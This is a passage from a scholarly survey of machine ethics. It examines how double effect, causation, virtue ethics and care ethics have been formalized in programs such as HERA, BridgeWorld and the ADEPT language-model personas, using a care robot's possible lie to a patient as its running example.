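Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not formalize the last requirement, because it needs difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

To test whether a harm is a means, they delete every statement that mentions the people or objects involved in it and check whether the good effect still follows. Without the heavy man on the bridge, nothing stops the trolley, so his death counts as a means. Without the person on the sidetrack, the switch still saves the others, so that death counts as a side effect. They call this definition "far from perfect" and note that it becomes less intuitive when the harm and the good effect involve the same object.

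Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulate only the switch and push versions of the trolley problem, with two people to save instead of five. Each death has a utility of −1, and the threshold is 0.5. The program permits the switch and rejects the push, which fails only the condition against harmful means. They supply the duty to save the two people as an input, and the program derives the agent's intention from it. They also say that their formalization covers Frances Kamm's doctrine of triple effect, which allows some harmful means that the agent doesn't intend. However, they don't simulate the trolley case they use to motivate that doctrine, and it's hard to see how the formalization could permit such means while keeping the condition against harmful means.

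Bonnemains and colleagues' module also rejects the push, but on two grounds, because the push violates the rule about means and is also labelled bad. The module would reject it even without the rule about means. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulation, the verdict depends entirely on the distinction between means and side effects, as it should in a test of double effect.

An agent's intentions can also change whether an act is permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving systems that must each hit either a human or a dog. One has learned to like killing dogs and intends to kill this one. Hitting the dog is impermissible for that system but permissible for the other, although the act and the utilities are the same. A utilitarian module would treat the two systems alike. Some philosophers would agree with the utilitarian module, because they think a driver with bad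 intentions should still hit the dog.

The versions also differ in how they test proportionality. HERA would allow four deaths as a side effect of saving five people, since −4 + 5 is more than zero. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's threshold can require a larger margin. Bonnemains and colleagues offer two tests that don't involve adding, and illustrate them with Sam, who is thinking of stealing a candy. Sam considers guilt proportionate to getting the candy, but considers punishment disproportionate.

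- In their "democratic" test, every bad fact must be proportional to some good one. The theft fails because of the punishment.
- In their "elitist" test, every good fact needs only one bad fact that is proportional to it. The theft passes because of the guilt.

The elitist test has an odd result. If punishment were the only bad fact, the theft would fail, so adding guilt makes it acceptable.

### The man thrown from the boat

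Lindner and colleagues defend throwing the biggest man off the overloaded boat by arguing that he would have drowned anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. This is wrong as an account of what happened, because the man died when the crew threw him overboard, and the boat never sank.

The but-for test fails here, as it does for the shot fired at a poisoned victim, because the death has a backup cause. It also fails when two sufficient causes act together. In an example from Sarmiento and colleagues, two factories discharge wastewater into a lake, and either discharge alone would make the water too dirty for a village's treatment plant. If both factories discharge at once, the village loses its water, but neither discharge is a but-for cause because the other would have been enough.

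Two richer accounts of causation give a better answer for the boat:

- **Halpern's:** one can hold other facts fixed at their actual values while removing the supposed cause. The boat did not sink. If we keep that fixed and remove the throw, the man lives, so the throw caused his death.
- **Richard Wright's NESS test:** a cause is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. The throw belongs to such a set. The sinking does not, because it never happened.

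Sarmiento and colleagues turn the NESS test into a logic program. Adopting either account would correct HERA's explanation but not its verdict. Even if the throw causes the man's death, the fourth condition rules it out only if his death causes the others to survive. In HERA's equations it does not, because the boat stays afloat once he is thrown out, whether or not he dies. The fifth condition also holds, since −1 + 3 is still more than zero. To forbid the throw, the modeller would have to change the model, for example by counting the man's being in the sea as a harm that keeps the boat afloat.

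The verdict itself may be defensible. Many people would allow the throw because the man cannot be saved, but would still say the crew killed him.

The same weakness produces a bad verdict in other cases. Suppose the care robot tells Mr. Smith two lies at once, either of which would be enough to make him exercise. Each false belief counts −1 and his health +5. Neither belief is a but-for cause of his health, because the other would have motivated him anyway. The fourth condition therefore holds and the total is 3, so HERA permits two lies although it forbids one. The NESS test counts each belief as a cause, so the module would forbid both lies.

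### Which device keeps the reasons

The three devices respond differently to a small change in the care robot's case. Suppose the robot's honest encouragement gets Mr. Smith to exercise. He also misunderstands a remark and believes that the robot will go to the junkyard, but this belief doesn't affect what he does. HERA's double effect module now permits the encouragement, because the false belief is now a side effect. A verdict based on a label changes only if the modeller relabels the act, and one based on a principle like MedEthEx's changes only if someone rescores the duties.

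Labelling acts as forbidden can reproduce any verdict the modeller already accepts, but not the reasons for it. Systems that learn how to weigh duties reproduce ethicists' verdicts in a narrow range of cases and show which duties were at stake, but they do not capture the judgment that Ross thought was needed to settle a conflict. Only the double-effect programs derive part of the theory's own reason for a verdict from the facts, by working out whether a harm is a means or a side effect. To do this accurately, a program also needs an adequate account of causation, which HERA's but-for test does not provide.

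## Attempts to formalize virtue ethics, and why many reasoners omit it

Virtue ethicists start from the character of the person acting, whereas the modules for utility, Kantian duties and double effect all start from an act. Few designers have tried to program character. Tolmeijer and colleagues found no system based on virtue ethics alone among the 48 they surveyed in 2020. In one system, Howard and Muntean combined it with particularism, and they wanted to evolve neural networks until a good set of virtues emerged. Stenseke reports in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) that they published only partial results, from networks that learned to spot anomalies in moral data.

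A newer count covers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists four papers under virtue ethics up to January 2024, and about a dozen each under consequentialism and deontology. It classes two of the four virtue ethics papers as theoretical work without experiments.

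### Why designers leave it out

Bonnemains and colleagues leave virtue ethics out of their system because virtues are complex human properties that seem difficult to confer on a machine. This is a good reason not to call a robot brave or generous, but a weaker reason to omit virtue ethics from a system that only judges decisions. A program could classify a lie as dishonest without being honest itself, just as their deontological module works without a sense of duty.

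Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest a more practical reason. Virtue ethics is about traits, which are hard to translate into instructions. "Be generous" doesn't specify how long a care robot should stay with a lonely patient. They also report Haber's view that every trait has a matching principle, which would let a designer program the principle and ignore the trait. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) adds that the dilemmas such agents would train on are hard to resolve, and proposes training the agents in role-playing games.

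### Learning honesty from a seller

*Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh, 2018) uses the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's exemplarism so that it doesn't have to define honesty. Zagzebski thinks moral words work in a similar way to "water", which people can use correctly without knowing any chemistry because they can point to some water. In her account, people admire certain individuals, called exemplars, and learn what honesty or courage is by studying them.

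Govindarajulu and colleagues turn this into a series of definitions:

1. A learner admires another agent's action if the learner is pleased and believes that the action had a total utility above zero. The total counts the states of the world that the action starts, minus those it ends, up to a chosen time.
2. An agent becomes an exemplar for a learner who has admired its actions n times.
3. A trait pairs a type of situation with a type of action. An agent has the trait if it has performed that type of action in at least m such situations.
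4. A learner who believes that an exemplar has a trait adopts it, and from then on performs the action whenever the situation arises.
5. A virtuous person is someone whom at least n agents treat as an exemplar, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous people have.

The program finds the type of situation by comparing examples and replacing whatever differs between them with a variable. If an exemplar is honest when talking to Jack and when talking to Jill, the learner concludes that it should be honest when talking to anyone. Two examples are enough, which Govindarajulu and colleagues see as an advantage over machine learning methods that need a lot of data, because people also learn virtues from a few examples or from instruction.

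Govindarajulu and colleagues set their demonstration in a small market. A seller has one new item and one old item, and describes both accurately when asked. An observer watches, learns a form of honesty and then accurately describes a different item. The program took 3.6 seconds. They specified in advance that the observer regarded the seller as an exemplar, so the demonstration covers learning and using a trait but not identifying an exemplar through admiration.

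The trait that the observer learns is also a little odd, because the observer describes an item truthfully only if it believes that doing so has positive utility. *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, defines the trait as stating the item's condition correctly. That is closer to honesty, but it has no exceptions, so a learner who generalized from Jack and Jill to everyone would also tell the murderer where the victim is hiding.

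The definition of a trait has a more serious problem, because it counts only the occasions when the agent performed the action. If m is 3, a seller who tells the truth to three customers and lies to ninety-seven has the trait of honesty, and also the trait of lying. The earlier version handled this better by requiring the agent to perform the action in a large fraction of the situations where it had alternatives.

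The learner also adopts any trait it believes an exemplar has, whether or not it admired the actions that show that trait. If the honest seller always interrupts customers, the learner will start interrupting people too.

Admiration depends on utilities, and Govindarajulu and colleagues admit that they have not explained where the utilities come from. They criticize the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who defines virtue as loving good states of affairs and hating bad ones, because nobody has shown that his account differs from consequentialism. The same question applies to their own account, since its learners admire only actions that they believe produce more good than bad.

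### Courage and generosity in BridgeWorld

Stenseke's agents learn mainly from experience, in a simulated world called BridgeWorld. A hundred agents live on a central island, and food grows on one of four islands around it. Each day, every agent crosses a bridge to look for food, with a 10% chance of falling into the water. An agent that runs out of energy starves. The agents sometimes have to decide whether to tell another agent where the food is, rescue one that has fallen in, or give food to one that begs.

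Each agent has three virtues, each a number from −1 to +1. Stenseke borrows Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between a deficiency and an excess, as courage lies between cowardice and recklessness. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and gives food if its generosity is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, a random number on the same scale. A stronger current makes it more likely that both agents drown.

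After each of these decisions, the agent adjusts the relevant number according to whether its action served its goal. Stenseke calls the goal the agent's type of eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. Some agents pursue only their own survival, some pursue praise from others, and some have a mix of selfish and selfless goals. In half of the learning experiments, agents could also copy the virtues of an exemplar, another agent that had been more successful at achieving the same goal.

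These are the mean death rates after 1,000 days, over ten runs:

| Goal | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| No goal or learning | 2.452 | Not tested |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 4.076 |
| Praise | 2.218 | 2.286 |
| Selfish and selfless | 1.843 | 1.803 |

The selfish agents did considerably worse when they copied exemplars, since they were copying whoever was best at being selfish. The praise-seeking agents did only slightly better than those that didn't learn. Stenseke attributes this partly to the praise they received for reckless rescues and for giving away food. Among the agents that didn't learn, the most self-sacrificing tended to die early and leave no descendants, which made the population more cautious.

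Only courage works much like Aristotle's mean, because it alone depends on how dangerous the situation is. An agent with a generosity of 0.1 gives away its food as readily as one with a generosity of 1, however hungry it is. The honesty scale, which Stenseke acknowledges is unconventional, runs from deceitfulness to truthfulness, whereas Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement.

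Because the agents learn from outcomes, this approach could be seen as a form of consequentialism. Stenseke replies that outcomes guide the learning but the agent's character produces its actions. This describes the program accurately, but a utilitarian who recommends good habits, as Hare did, could say the same. The method also works equally well for vices, since agents learn to let each other drown if the designer chooses the selfish goal.

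### Practical wisdom and feeling

Aristotle's virtuous person has practical wisdom and appropriate feelings, acts from a firm character and chooses the act for its own sake.

Neither system has much practical wisdom. The market observer has one trait and nothing to weigh it against. Stenseke's general design includes a network that recognizes which virtue a situation calls for, but in BridgeWorld he matches each kind of request to one virtue in advance, so honesty and generosity never conflict. He lists conflicts between virtues as an unresolved issue. The care robot would face one immediately, because kindness to Mr. Smith might favour the lie that honesty rules out.

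Language models can at least discuss both sides of such a conflict, but they can use virtue words to justify opposite decisions. In an example from *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct describes leniency towards a remorseful employee as mercy and firing the same employee as steadfastness. Both descriptions sound Aristotelian, but a person with practical wisdom would know which virtue mattered more in this case.

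Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, try to measure practical wisdom directly. Their system, VirtueMap, has a model rank five responses to each of seven dilemmas and compares the rankings with reference orderings for practical wisdom, justice, truthfulness, courage and temperance. They kept an ordering only if at least 95% of more than 100 evaluations confirmed it. VirtueMap can therefore show whether a model recognizes what most people consider wise, but practical wisdom matters most in cases where people agree less. Ranking the responses it is given is also easier for a model than noticing, without being asked, that a situation calls for courage.

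The exemplarist system is the only one of these designs that includes an emotion, but it does so when the observer learns a virtue rather than when it acts on one, where Aristotle would most want it. The observer must be "pleased" to admire the seller, an undefined condition that the modeller supplies. Once the observer has learned honesty, it can tell the truth without feeling anything. BridgeWorld's courageous agents have no fear to manage and simply compare a number with the current.

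*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that current language models have internal states that function in some ways like emotions and affect the models' behavior. But character would also require stable dispositions to respond appropriately as circumstances change, which a list of approved outputs cannot provide.

### Stable character and acting for its own sake

Govindarajulu and colleagues give stability and consistency as reasons to want virtuous robots, since people could predict what such robots would do. Their learner is stable because nothing in the definitions removes a trait. BridgeWorld's agents, by contrast, adjust their traits throughout their lives.

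In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) propose testing the stability of an agent's habits by changing its incentives or partners, but they have not run these tests. One method they recommend, affinity-based reinforcement learning, gives the agent a model of virtuous behaviour, called a prior, and penalizes departures from it. The agent maximizes E[R] − λL, where E[R] is its expected reward, L is its average squared distance from the prior and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In an earlier experiment based on the video game *Papers, Please*, the agent chose the virtuous action more often as λ increased.

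A simple case shows how this differs from a firm character. Suppose the prior says to tell the truth 90% of the time, and each lie earns a reward of r. If p is the probability of telling the truth, the agent maximizes r(1 − p) − λ(p − 0.9)². The best value is p = 0.9 − r/(2λ), or 0 if that is negative. With λ at 5, the results are:

| Reward for a lie | How often the agent tells the truth |
|---|---|
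| 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 9 or more | Never |

A trained agent would keep its habits until someone retrained it, so it might still pass a short test. But if it kept learning, a large enough bribe would always corrupt it, whereas an honest person in McDowell's sense would see no reason to take the bribe.

Virtue ethics also requires choosing a virtuous act for its own sake, but the affinity-based agent tells the truth because truth-telling scores well, and BridgeWorld's agents develop whichever traits serve their goals. Ghasemi and Crowley ask whether any such method can avoid reducing all ethical guidance to a single reward, and suggest that this reduction may be a structural limit of standard reinforcement learning.

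However, training by reward doesn't rule out virtue. Children often tell the truth for praise at first and only later come to value honesty. To show that a machine had changed in the same way, designers would need evidence of why it now tells the truth, and none of these experiments tests for that.

### Whether judging a single act changes the subject

A virtue module in a system like HERA would have to assess one act at a time, which may misrepresent the theory. Stenseke describes virtue ethics as concerned with *being* rather than *doing*. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether a person or machine is virtuous from an action, or even a series of actions, without knowing the reasons behind them. If the care robot tells Mr. Smith the truth today, HERA's model provides no evidence that the robot is honest.

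In the best-known reply, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an action is right if and only if it is what a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do in the circumstances. Virtue ethicists can therefore judge single acts without first judging the agent's whole life. Hursthouse also describes "v-rules", such as "do what is just" and "do not do what is dishonest". A module could use the rule about dishonesty to forbid the lie to Mr. Smith, whether or not the robot has a character.

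Hursthouse's reply justifies giving a verdict, but the module still has to work out what a virtuous agent would do. A v-rule about kindness might recommend the lie, and the rules don't determine which virtue should take priority.

In some situations, it is also unclear what a virtuous agent would do. If the robot has already lied to Mr. Smith, it should probably admit this and apologize, but a virtuous agent would not be in this position because it would not have told the lie. The module might instead have to work out what a virtuous person would advise.

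Designers also have to choose between two definitions of a good act. Suppose the woman on the subway helps the elderly man only to impress her friends. Her action is right on Hursthouse's definition, because a virtuous person would do the same. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, virtue ethicists call an action good if the agent manifests virtue in doing it, and hers doesn't manifest benevolence. A module using Hursthouse's definition needs only the act and the circumstances as input. A module using the other definition also needs the woman's motive and some evidence of how she usually behaves. HERA could partly represent the motive as an intention, but it couldn't represent the evidence of her usual behavior.

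## Care ethics and the difficulty of encoding it

A few philosophers, including Michael Slote, treat care ethics as a kind of virtue ethics. Collins, in *Care Ethics*, calls this a minority view. A virtue module has to represent the agent's motives and habits, but a care module would also have to represent what the person receiving care needs, how they depend on the agent and how they respond.

### Gilligan, Noddings, Held and Tronto

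Care ethics grew out of a dispute about how to measure moral development. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg ranked people by how they reasoned about dilemmas, with universal principles at the top. One dilemma asks whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that would save his wife but that he cannot afford. Gilligan's *In a Different Voice* (1982) compares the answers of two eleven-year-olds. Jake says that Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy thinks he should neither steal it nor let his wife die. She suggests a loan, worries about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to jail, and wants the people involved to talk. Her answers scored about a stage lower than Jake's on Kohlberg's scale.

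Gilligan blamed the scale for Amy's low score. In her view, Amy was reasoning well, but about "a narrative of relationships that extends over time" rather than about which principle should take priority. Amy also rejected the list of options she was given, which HERA cannot do.

Noddings described care as a relation between the "one-caring" and the "cared-for". The one-caring attends fully to the other person, which involves "feeling with" them (quoted in *Feminist Ethics*). In *Caring* (1984), Noddings adds that the relation is complete only if the cared-for recognizes the care. If a nurse does everything correctly but the patient feels merely handled, the relation is incomplete.

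Virginia Held emphasizes that persons are relational, meaning that their relationships partly make them who they are, rather than that they start out independent and then choose their ties. She also doubts that a general rule explains why someone should honour their father. As Collins reports her argument, the reason is that this particular father is worth honouring, which only the details of their life together can explain.

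Joan Tronto divided care into four phases and matched each with a moral quality:

| Phase | What happens | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Caring about | Someone notices a need | Attentiveness |
| Taking care of | Someone accepts the job of meeting it | Responsibility |
| Care-giving | Someone does the work | Competence |
| Care-receiving | The recipient responds, and the carer checks whether the care helped | Responsiveness |

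*The Capacity to Care* (2026) describes these phases as a cycle, because the response can reveal new needs. Tronto later added "caring with", which concerns the social and institutional conditions that make care possible.

### What a case description leaves out

Collins describes a man who lives near his lonely mother's rest home but never visits her. Most people think he has a stronger responsibility to visit her than to visit the other lonely residents. A HERA model could represent a visit to his mother and a visit to another resident identically, because each makes one person less lonely. The Kantian module's list of persons does not distinguish the visits either, because replacing one resident with another on the list does not change the verdict.

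A designer could fix this example by adding entries such as "is the mother of" and "depends on", but Held's argument suggests this would not be enough. "Mother" names only a role, but the reasons for visiting may come from what the two have done for each other over forty years. The designer could enter some of that history, but would first have to decide which parts matter.

Needs are harder to enter, because carers often discover them while caring. HERA's modeller decides before the program runs that Mr. Smith's health is worth +5. Collins says that sympathy means seeing the world as the other person sees it, rather than imagining oneself in their situation. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) makes a similar point about AI in general, arguing that human values are not fixed objects that exist before care, ready to be encoded.

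This difficulty may not be permanent. Kolker and colleagues' planner evaluates sequences of actions, so a designer could include "ask Mr. Smith what is wrong" as an early step and make the later steps depend on his answer. But the designer would still have to anticipate the kinds of answers he might give.

A module must also evaluate an action before anyone knows how the recipient will respond. Collins partly solves this by separating how good an act of care turned out to be from how strong the reasons for it were. Suppose two people each drive an injured dog to the vet, and one gets stuck in traffic and arrives too late. That person's care was worse, but both had equally strong reasons to try and deserve equal praise. A module could therefore evaluate an action by how likely it is to meet a need. But it could not adjust the care after seeing the recipient's response, which is what Tronto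 means by responsiveness, unless it ran again with a new model.

### Whether care ethicists can use principles

Many care ethicists would object to such a module even if its models were complete, because they distrust general principles. Noddings complains that highly mathematical schemes absorb people in "the intricacies of the game instead of the plight of real people".

Collins replies by separating deliberation from justification, much as some utilitarians separate a method for making decisions from a standard for judging which acts are right. Someone who sees a toddler drowning in a shallow pond should just jump in, and can later justify the rescue by appealing to the value of human life. Care ethicists can therefore reject principles in deliberation and still use them in justification.

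Collins also thinks that principles have some place in deliberation. Sympathy may pull a carer equally towards two people, and a nurse dividing time among patients sometimes has to set sympathy aside.

The remaining question is whether any principle of care says enough to be useful. Noddings considers the principle that one should always establish, maintain or enhance caring relations. She accepts it as true, but thinks it explains very little. Collins offers three more informative principles:

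- Eva Feder Kittay's principle of social responsibility asks people to give care according to their capacity and receive it according to their need, with enough institutional support for the carers.
- Daniel Engster's principle of subsidiarity assigns care to the most local and personal level possible, and tells people to help others care for themselves.
- Collins's own dependency principle says that if an important interest is unfulfilled, and someone can fulfil it at a cost that is not too high, that person has a responsibility to do so.

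These examples show that a care module is at least possible. A program like HERA gives justifications, so it does not matter much that a good carer would never deliberate that way. However, Collins only argues that care ethicists *can* use principles as justifications, not that they should. Someone who agrees with Held about honouring one's father will regard any care module of this kind as a simplification.

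### Designing robots for care

The best-developed application of care ethics to robots avoids the problem of encoding it by leaving the ethical reasoning to people. Aimee van Wynsberghe's care-centred value-sensitive design asks designers to study a care practice before building a robot for it. According to *From care practices to speculative vignettes*, they look at the context, the practice, the people involved, the type of robot and four values taken from Tronto. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, the stated aim is for care values to come about through the robot's use.

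For example, designers of a lifting robot might ask whether nurses learn something about a patient's condition from lifting the patient by hand. If so, a robot that lifts patients perfectly could still reduce attentiveness. The robot would not need to represent attentiveness.

This approach accounts for relationships because people who know the ward can examine them. But it produces a design rather than a verdict, so it cannot supply the missing row in HERA's tables. There is also little evidence of how well it works. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* describes the work as widely acclaimed but reports no known empirical study that follows the method. More recently, *It's still 100% on me* (2026) uses care ethics in a similar way to examine how physicians' fear of legal consequences can keep them from caring practices when they use AI tools.

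### Language models in the role of care ethicist

No multi-theory reasoner built from formulas seems to have a care module, though it is hard to be certain. The seven principles listed for HERA, for example, do not include care. Language models have made it much easier to add care ethics to a system, because a designer only has to describe it in words.

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) gives the most detailed description of how care ethics can be encoded. Its system, ADEPT, uses OpenAI's o3 model to play personas that debate each other. The Care Ethicist's file contains a principle, typical questions, criteria for decisions and a list of "forbidden moves". The questions include who is most vulnerable and how a decision would affect trust. The persona must not abstract away from individual relationships or justify harm by impersonal rules or total outcomes alone.

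Zohny tested ADEPT on a shortage in which 58 patients needed ventilators and only 32 were available. The personas had to choose one of four allocation rules. The Care Ethicist voted to rank patients by prognosis and settle ties with a lottery that gave an extra ticket to people from deprived areas and front-line health staff. It argued that this rule protected the bond between patients, families and staff, because routinely taking ventilators away would keep families and clinicians in dread.

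The Care Ethicist's reasons sound like care ethics, but they do not clearly support its vote for the lottery rule. Its main argument supports another of the four rules at least as well, because that rule explicitly prohibits withdrawing a ventilator to give it to someone else, while the lottery rule does not mention withdrawal. The extra ticket for people from deprived areas, which the persona also welcomed, does favour the lottery.

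The case also gives none of the 58 patients a name, a family or a history, so the Care Ethicist persona has no individual relationships to consider and can hardly avoid the first move its instructions forbid. On this point the instructions are stricter than the theory, because care ethicists who write about policy would accept that a hospital needs a general rule.

Other systems use much thinner descriptions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, let a language model choose from 37 "grounds" for moral reasoning, one of them a short description of care ethics. The model may not use every ground it chooses. In one example, it chose ten and explicitly relied on two. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) uses "familial loyalty" to introduce relational ethics into trolley problems, but this omits most of what care ethicists say about need and dependence.

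*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that telling a model to adopt a theory's perspective often produced vague answers. Its designers instead gave the care persona a biography, as a social welfare student with volunteering experience. This made the personas' positions more distinctive but also harder to interpret, since an answer may reflect the model's associations with social welfare students rather than the implications of care ethics.

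### The lying robot from Mr. Smith's side

HERA's model of the care robot starts after someone has noticed a need and given the robot the job of meeting it. It ends when Mr. Smith is healthy or unhealthy. In Tronto's terms, it covers only care-giving. A care ethicist would want to know much more:

- **Why is Mr. Smith unmotivated?** Grief, pain and boredom call for different kinds of help.
- **What does he think he needs?** He may want company more than exercise.
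- **How far does he depend on the robot?** Deceiving someone who cannot send the robot away may be a worse abuse of power.
- **Who else cares for him?** His family and the staff might have to keep up the lie.
- **How would he react if he found out?** He might laugh, or he might stop trusting anyone who offers help.
- **What happens next month?** The robot may have to repeat the lie or invent a new one.
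- **What else could the robot do?** It could ask him what is wrong or invite a friend to walk with him.

The content of the lie matters too. The threat of the junkyard presumably motivates Mr. Smith because he cares what happens to the robot, so the lie exploits his concern. It also reverses the relationship by making a man who needs care believe he must protect his carer. HERA's model represents the lie only as a false belief with a value of −1, so it would give the same verdict if the robot had lied about the weather.

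Like Amy, a care ethicist would probably look for an alternative to lying first. If there were none, care ethicists might disagree about whether to lie. On Collins's account, an action is caring if the agent intends it to fulfil the recipient's interests, and its value depends partly on how well it does so. A lie that restored Mr. Smith's health could meet that description. But Collins also says that the important interests will often be the ones the recipient endorses, including autonomy, so the lie could fall short if he would object to it. There may therefore be no agreed verdict for a care module to reproduce.

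### Giving relationships weights

The simplest way to encode care is to multiply the effects on each person by a weight for how close that person is to the agent. This does not improve the verdict on the lie. Mr. Smith is the only person affected, so with weight w, lying scores 4w and refraining scores −5w. Lying scores higher for any positive weight, and its advantage of 9w grows as the relationship becomes closer, so the module would recommend deceiving a loved one more strongly than a stranger.

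Weights can change a verdict when several people are affected, but not always for the better. Suppose a care worker has known Mr. Smith for years and gives him a weight of 3, while Mrs. Jones, who arrived yesterday, has a weight of 1. A chat would be worth 2 to Mr. Smith, and help after a fall would be worth 5 to Mrs. Jones. The weighted scores are 6 and 5, which favors the chat. A care ethicist would send the worker to Mrs. Jones, who needs help more. Adding a weight for need would correct this, but someone would have to decide how to weigh need against closeness.

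Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, have a more interesting formula, which scores the relationships themselves. They represent people as points in a network and add up the value of the connections near the agent:

Σₜ γᵗ Σ₍ᵤ,ᵥ₎ ψᵤᵥ(sᵤ(t), sᵥ(t))

Here sᵤ(t) is the state of person u at time t, ψᵤᵥ is the value of the connection between u and v when they are in those states, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later times count less. Their utilitarian formula also includes a term for how each individual is doing, but the care formula does not.

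Suppose the connection between Mr. Smith and the robot is worth 1 in every week that he trusts it and 0 afterwards, and γ is 0.9. Over a long period, honesty scores about 10. A lie that he discovers after ten weeks scores about 6.5, so the formula counts the loss of trust, which HERA misses. But a lie that he never discovers scores the same as honesty. Unless the modeller makes the value of the connection depend on his health, a robot that kept his trust while his health collapsed would also score the same as one that helped him recover.

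Collins would say this gets the order of explanation wrong, because relationships matter for the sake of the people in them. Kanwal and colleagues call their versions of the theories deliberately schematic, and they were not trying to build a care module. They treat each theory as an efficient way for an agent with limited time and computing power to approximate one underlying measure of welfare. Care ethicists are unlikely to accept that description of their theory, because they think other theories overlook something important.

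### A list of caring duties

Another partial encoding turns Tronto's four qualities into duties and scores each action on them from −2 to +2, as MedEthEx does with its duties. With some illustrative scores, the lying case looks like this:

| Action | Attentiveness | Responsibility | Competence | Responsiveness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | +1 | +2 | +2 | −2 | 3 |
| Encourage honestly, with little effect | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 2 |

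The total favours the lie because the robot's competence makes up for ignoring how Mr. Smith would feel about it. Tronto would not allow this because, as *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) explains, she thinks care fails if any one of the qualities is missing, however good the others are.

A designer could respect this by requiring a positive score on all four, much as HERA requires an action to meet all the conditions of double effect. The lie then fails on responsiveness and the encouragement fails on competence, so the module forbids both. A carer would take that result as a reason to find out what Mr. Smith would enjoy, but the module can only report that nothing on its list is good enough.

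The scores also don't show the work of caring that goes into choosing them. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, a paper on data centres' water use, proposes a numerical "Community Responsiveness Weight" but says that responsiveness requires communication from the community. Nobody could choose that number well without listening to the community. Similarly, a modeller who gives the lie −2 for responsiveness has already considered how Mr. Smith would react.

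The more informative principles do better than the scores. Collins's dependency principle is easy to write as a rule: an agent is responsible when someone has an important, unfulfilled interest, the agent can fulfil it, and the burden of doing so is acceptable. This rule makes the robot responsible for Mr. Smith's health, but it does not determine whether lying is an acceptable means. It also gives a daughter and a passing stranger the same responsibility if helping would burden them equally.

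Engster's principle fills some of these gaps. It favours care at the most personal level, which could mean that the daughter should talk to Mr. Smith instead of the robot. It also favours helping people care for themselves. The lie gets him to exercise for the robot's sake, so he might stop once the robot left. A module with both principles could reject the lie for a reason that care ethicists would recognize, but only if someone had told it that encouragement helps him look after himself and the lie does not. Learning this about Mr. Smith takes the attention to him that Collins and Noddings consider central to care.

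### Objections to care ethics

Some of the difficulty may come from care ethics itself. Critics worry that it justifies favouritism, since people naturally care more for those close to them. A robot that gave better care to residents it had known longer would be unfair. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics*, the theory originally seemed most suited to private life but has since become a political theory too. Collins explains that it can extend to strangers if relationships, including ones that do not exist yet, are judged by their value to the people in them. This gives people reason to support institutions that help distant people in poverty, but it also makes the theory less distinctive, because a utilitarian could support them for a similar reason.

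The Ethics Centre reports a different objection, raised by feminists, that care ethics encourages women to look after others while society fails to value carers. A module that considered only Mr. Smith's needs might tell his daughter to give up her job. But the women Gilligan studied saw responsibilities to themselves as well as to others, Kittay's principle requires support for carers, and Collins's limits the burden on them. A faithful module would therefore have to consider carers' needs too. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* brings the problem of exploitation into van Wynsberghe's design method, so the concern remains even when a robot takes over some of the work.

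Critics also call care ethics vague, since "care" can describe almost any commitment. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* points out that drug cartels care about their operations too. Collins responds that a caring attitude is morally valuable only if it responds positively to someone's interests. That excludes much of what a cartel cares about, but it leaves open how to compare one person's interests with another's.

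Collins does not expect care ethics to answer every such question, because care ethicists do not claim that it covers all of morality. Duties to keep promises, make up for harm and leave people alone come from outside it. A care module that returned "permissible" for the robot's lie would therefore go beyond the theory. A more faithful output would be that the lie meets a need but takes advantage of Mr. Smith's dependence, leaving the overall verdict to someone who had also considered the other duties.

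## How much the verdict depends on the description of the case

A care module would rely on someone else to notice what Mr. Smith needs, but every other module also starts from a description that a person has written. If that person settles the moral question while writing the description, the module only repeats that person's answer. Berreby and colleagues criticized earlier machine ethics programs for this.

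Berreby and colleagues criticize a program by Pereira and others that prohibits intentional killing. The prohibition is general, but the program identifies an action as an intentional killing only by finding a line that lists it as one. Nothing in the program connects the action to the death, so the program cannot work out who is responsible, and programmers have to write a new program for each scenario. Berreby and colleagues wanted to "displace the burden of moral reasoning from the programmer to the program itself".

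### Four models instead of one label

Their framework divides the work among four models:

- The action model contains the starting situation and the preconditions and effects of each event. It simulates each available action and records what happens at every moment.
- The causal model traces chains through this record. An event causes the facts it brings about, and a fact helps to cause any event that requires it.
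- The model of the good rates events as good or bad.
- The model of the right uses the causal chains, and the ratings if the theory needs them, to determine which actions are permissible.

Berreby and colleagues consider the first two models entirely free of ethics, so all eight principles they ran on the three experimental treatments could share those models.

The causal model is useful for Gamma, the treatment in which 30 of the 50 cured patients need organs from the 30 who die. The program follows the chain from the treatment to the deaths and from the deaths to the cures, so nobody has to label Gamma as a treatment that uses people. Its double effect rule then forbids Gamma because a bad event leads to a good one.

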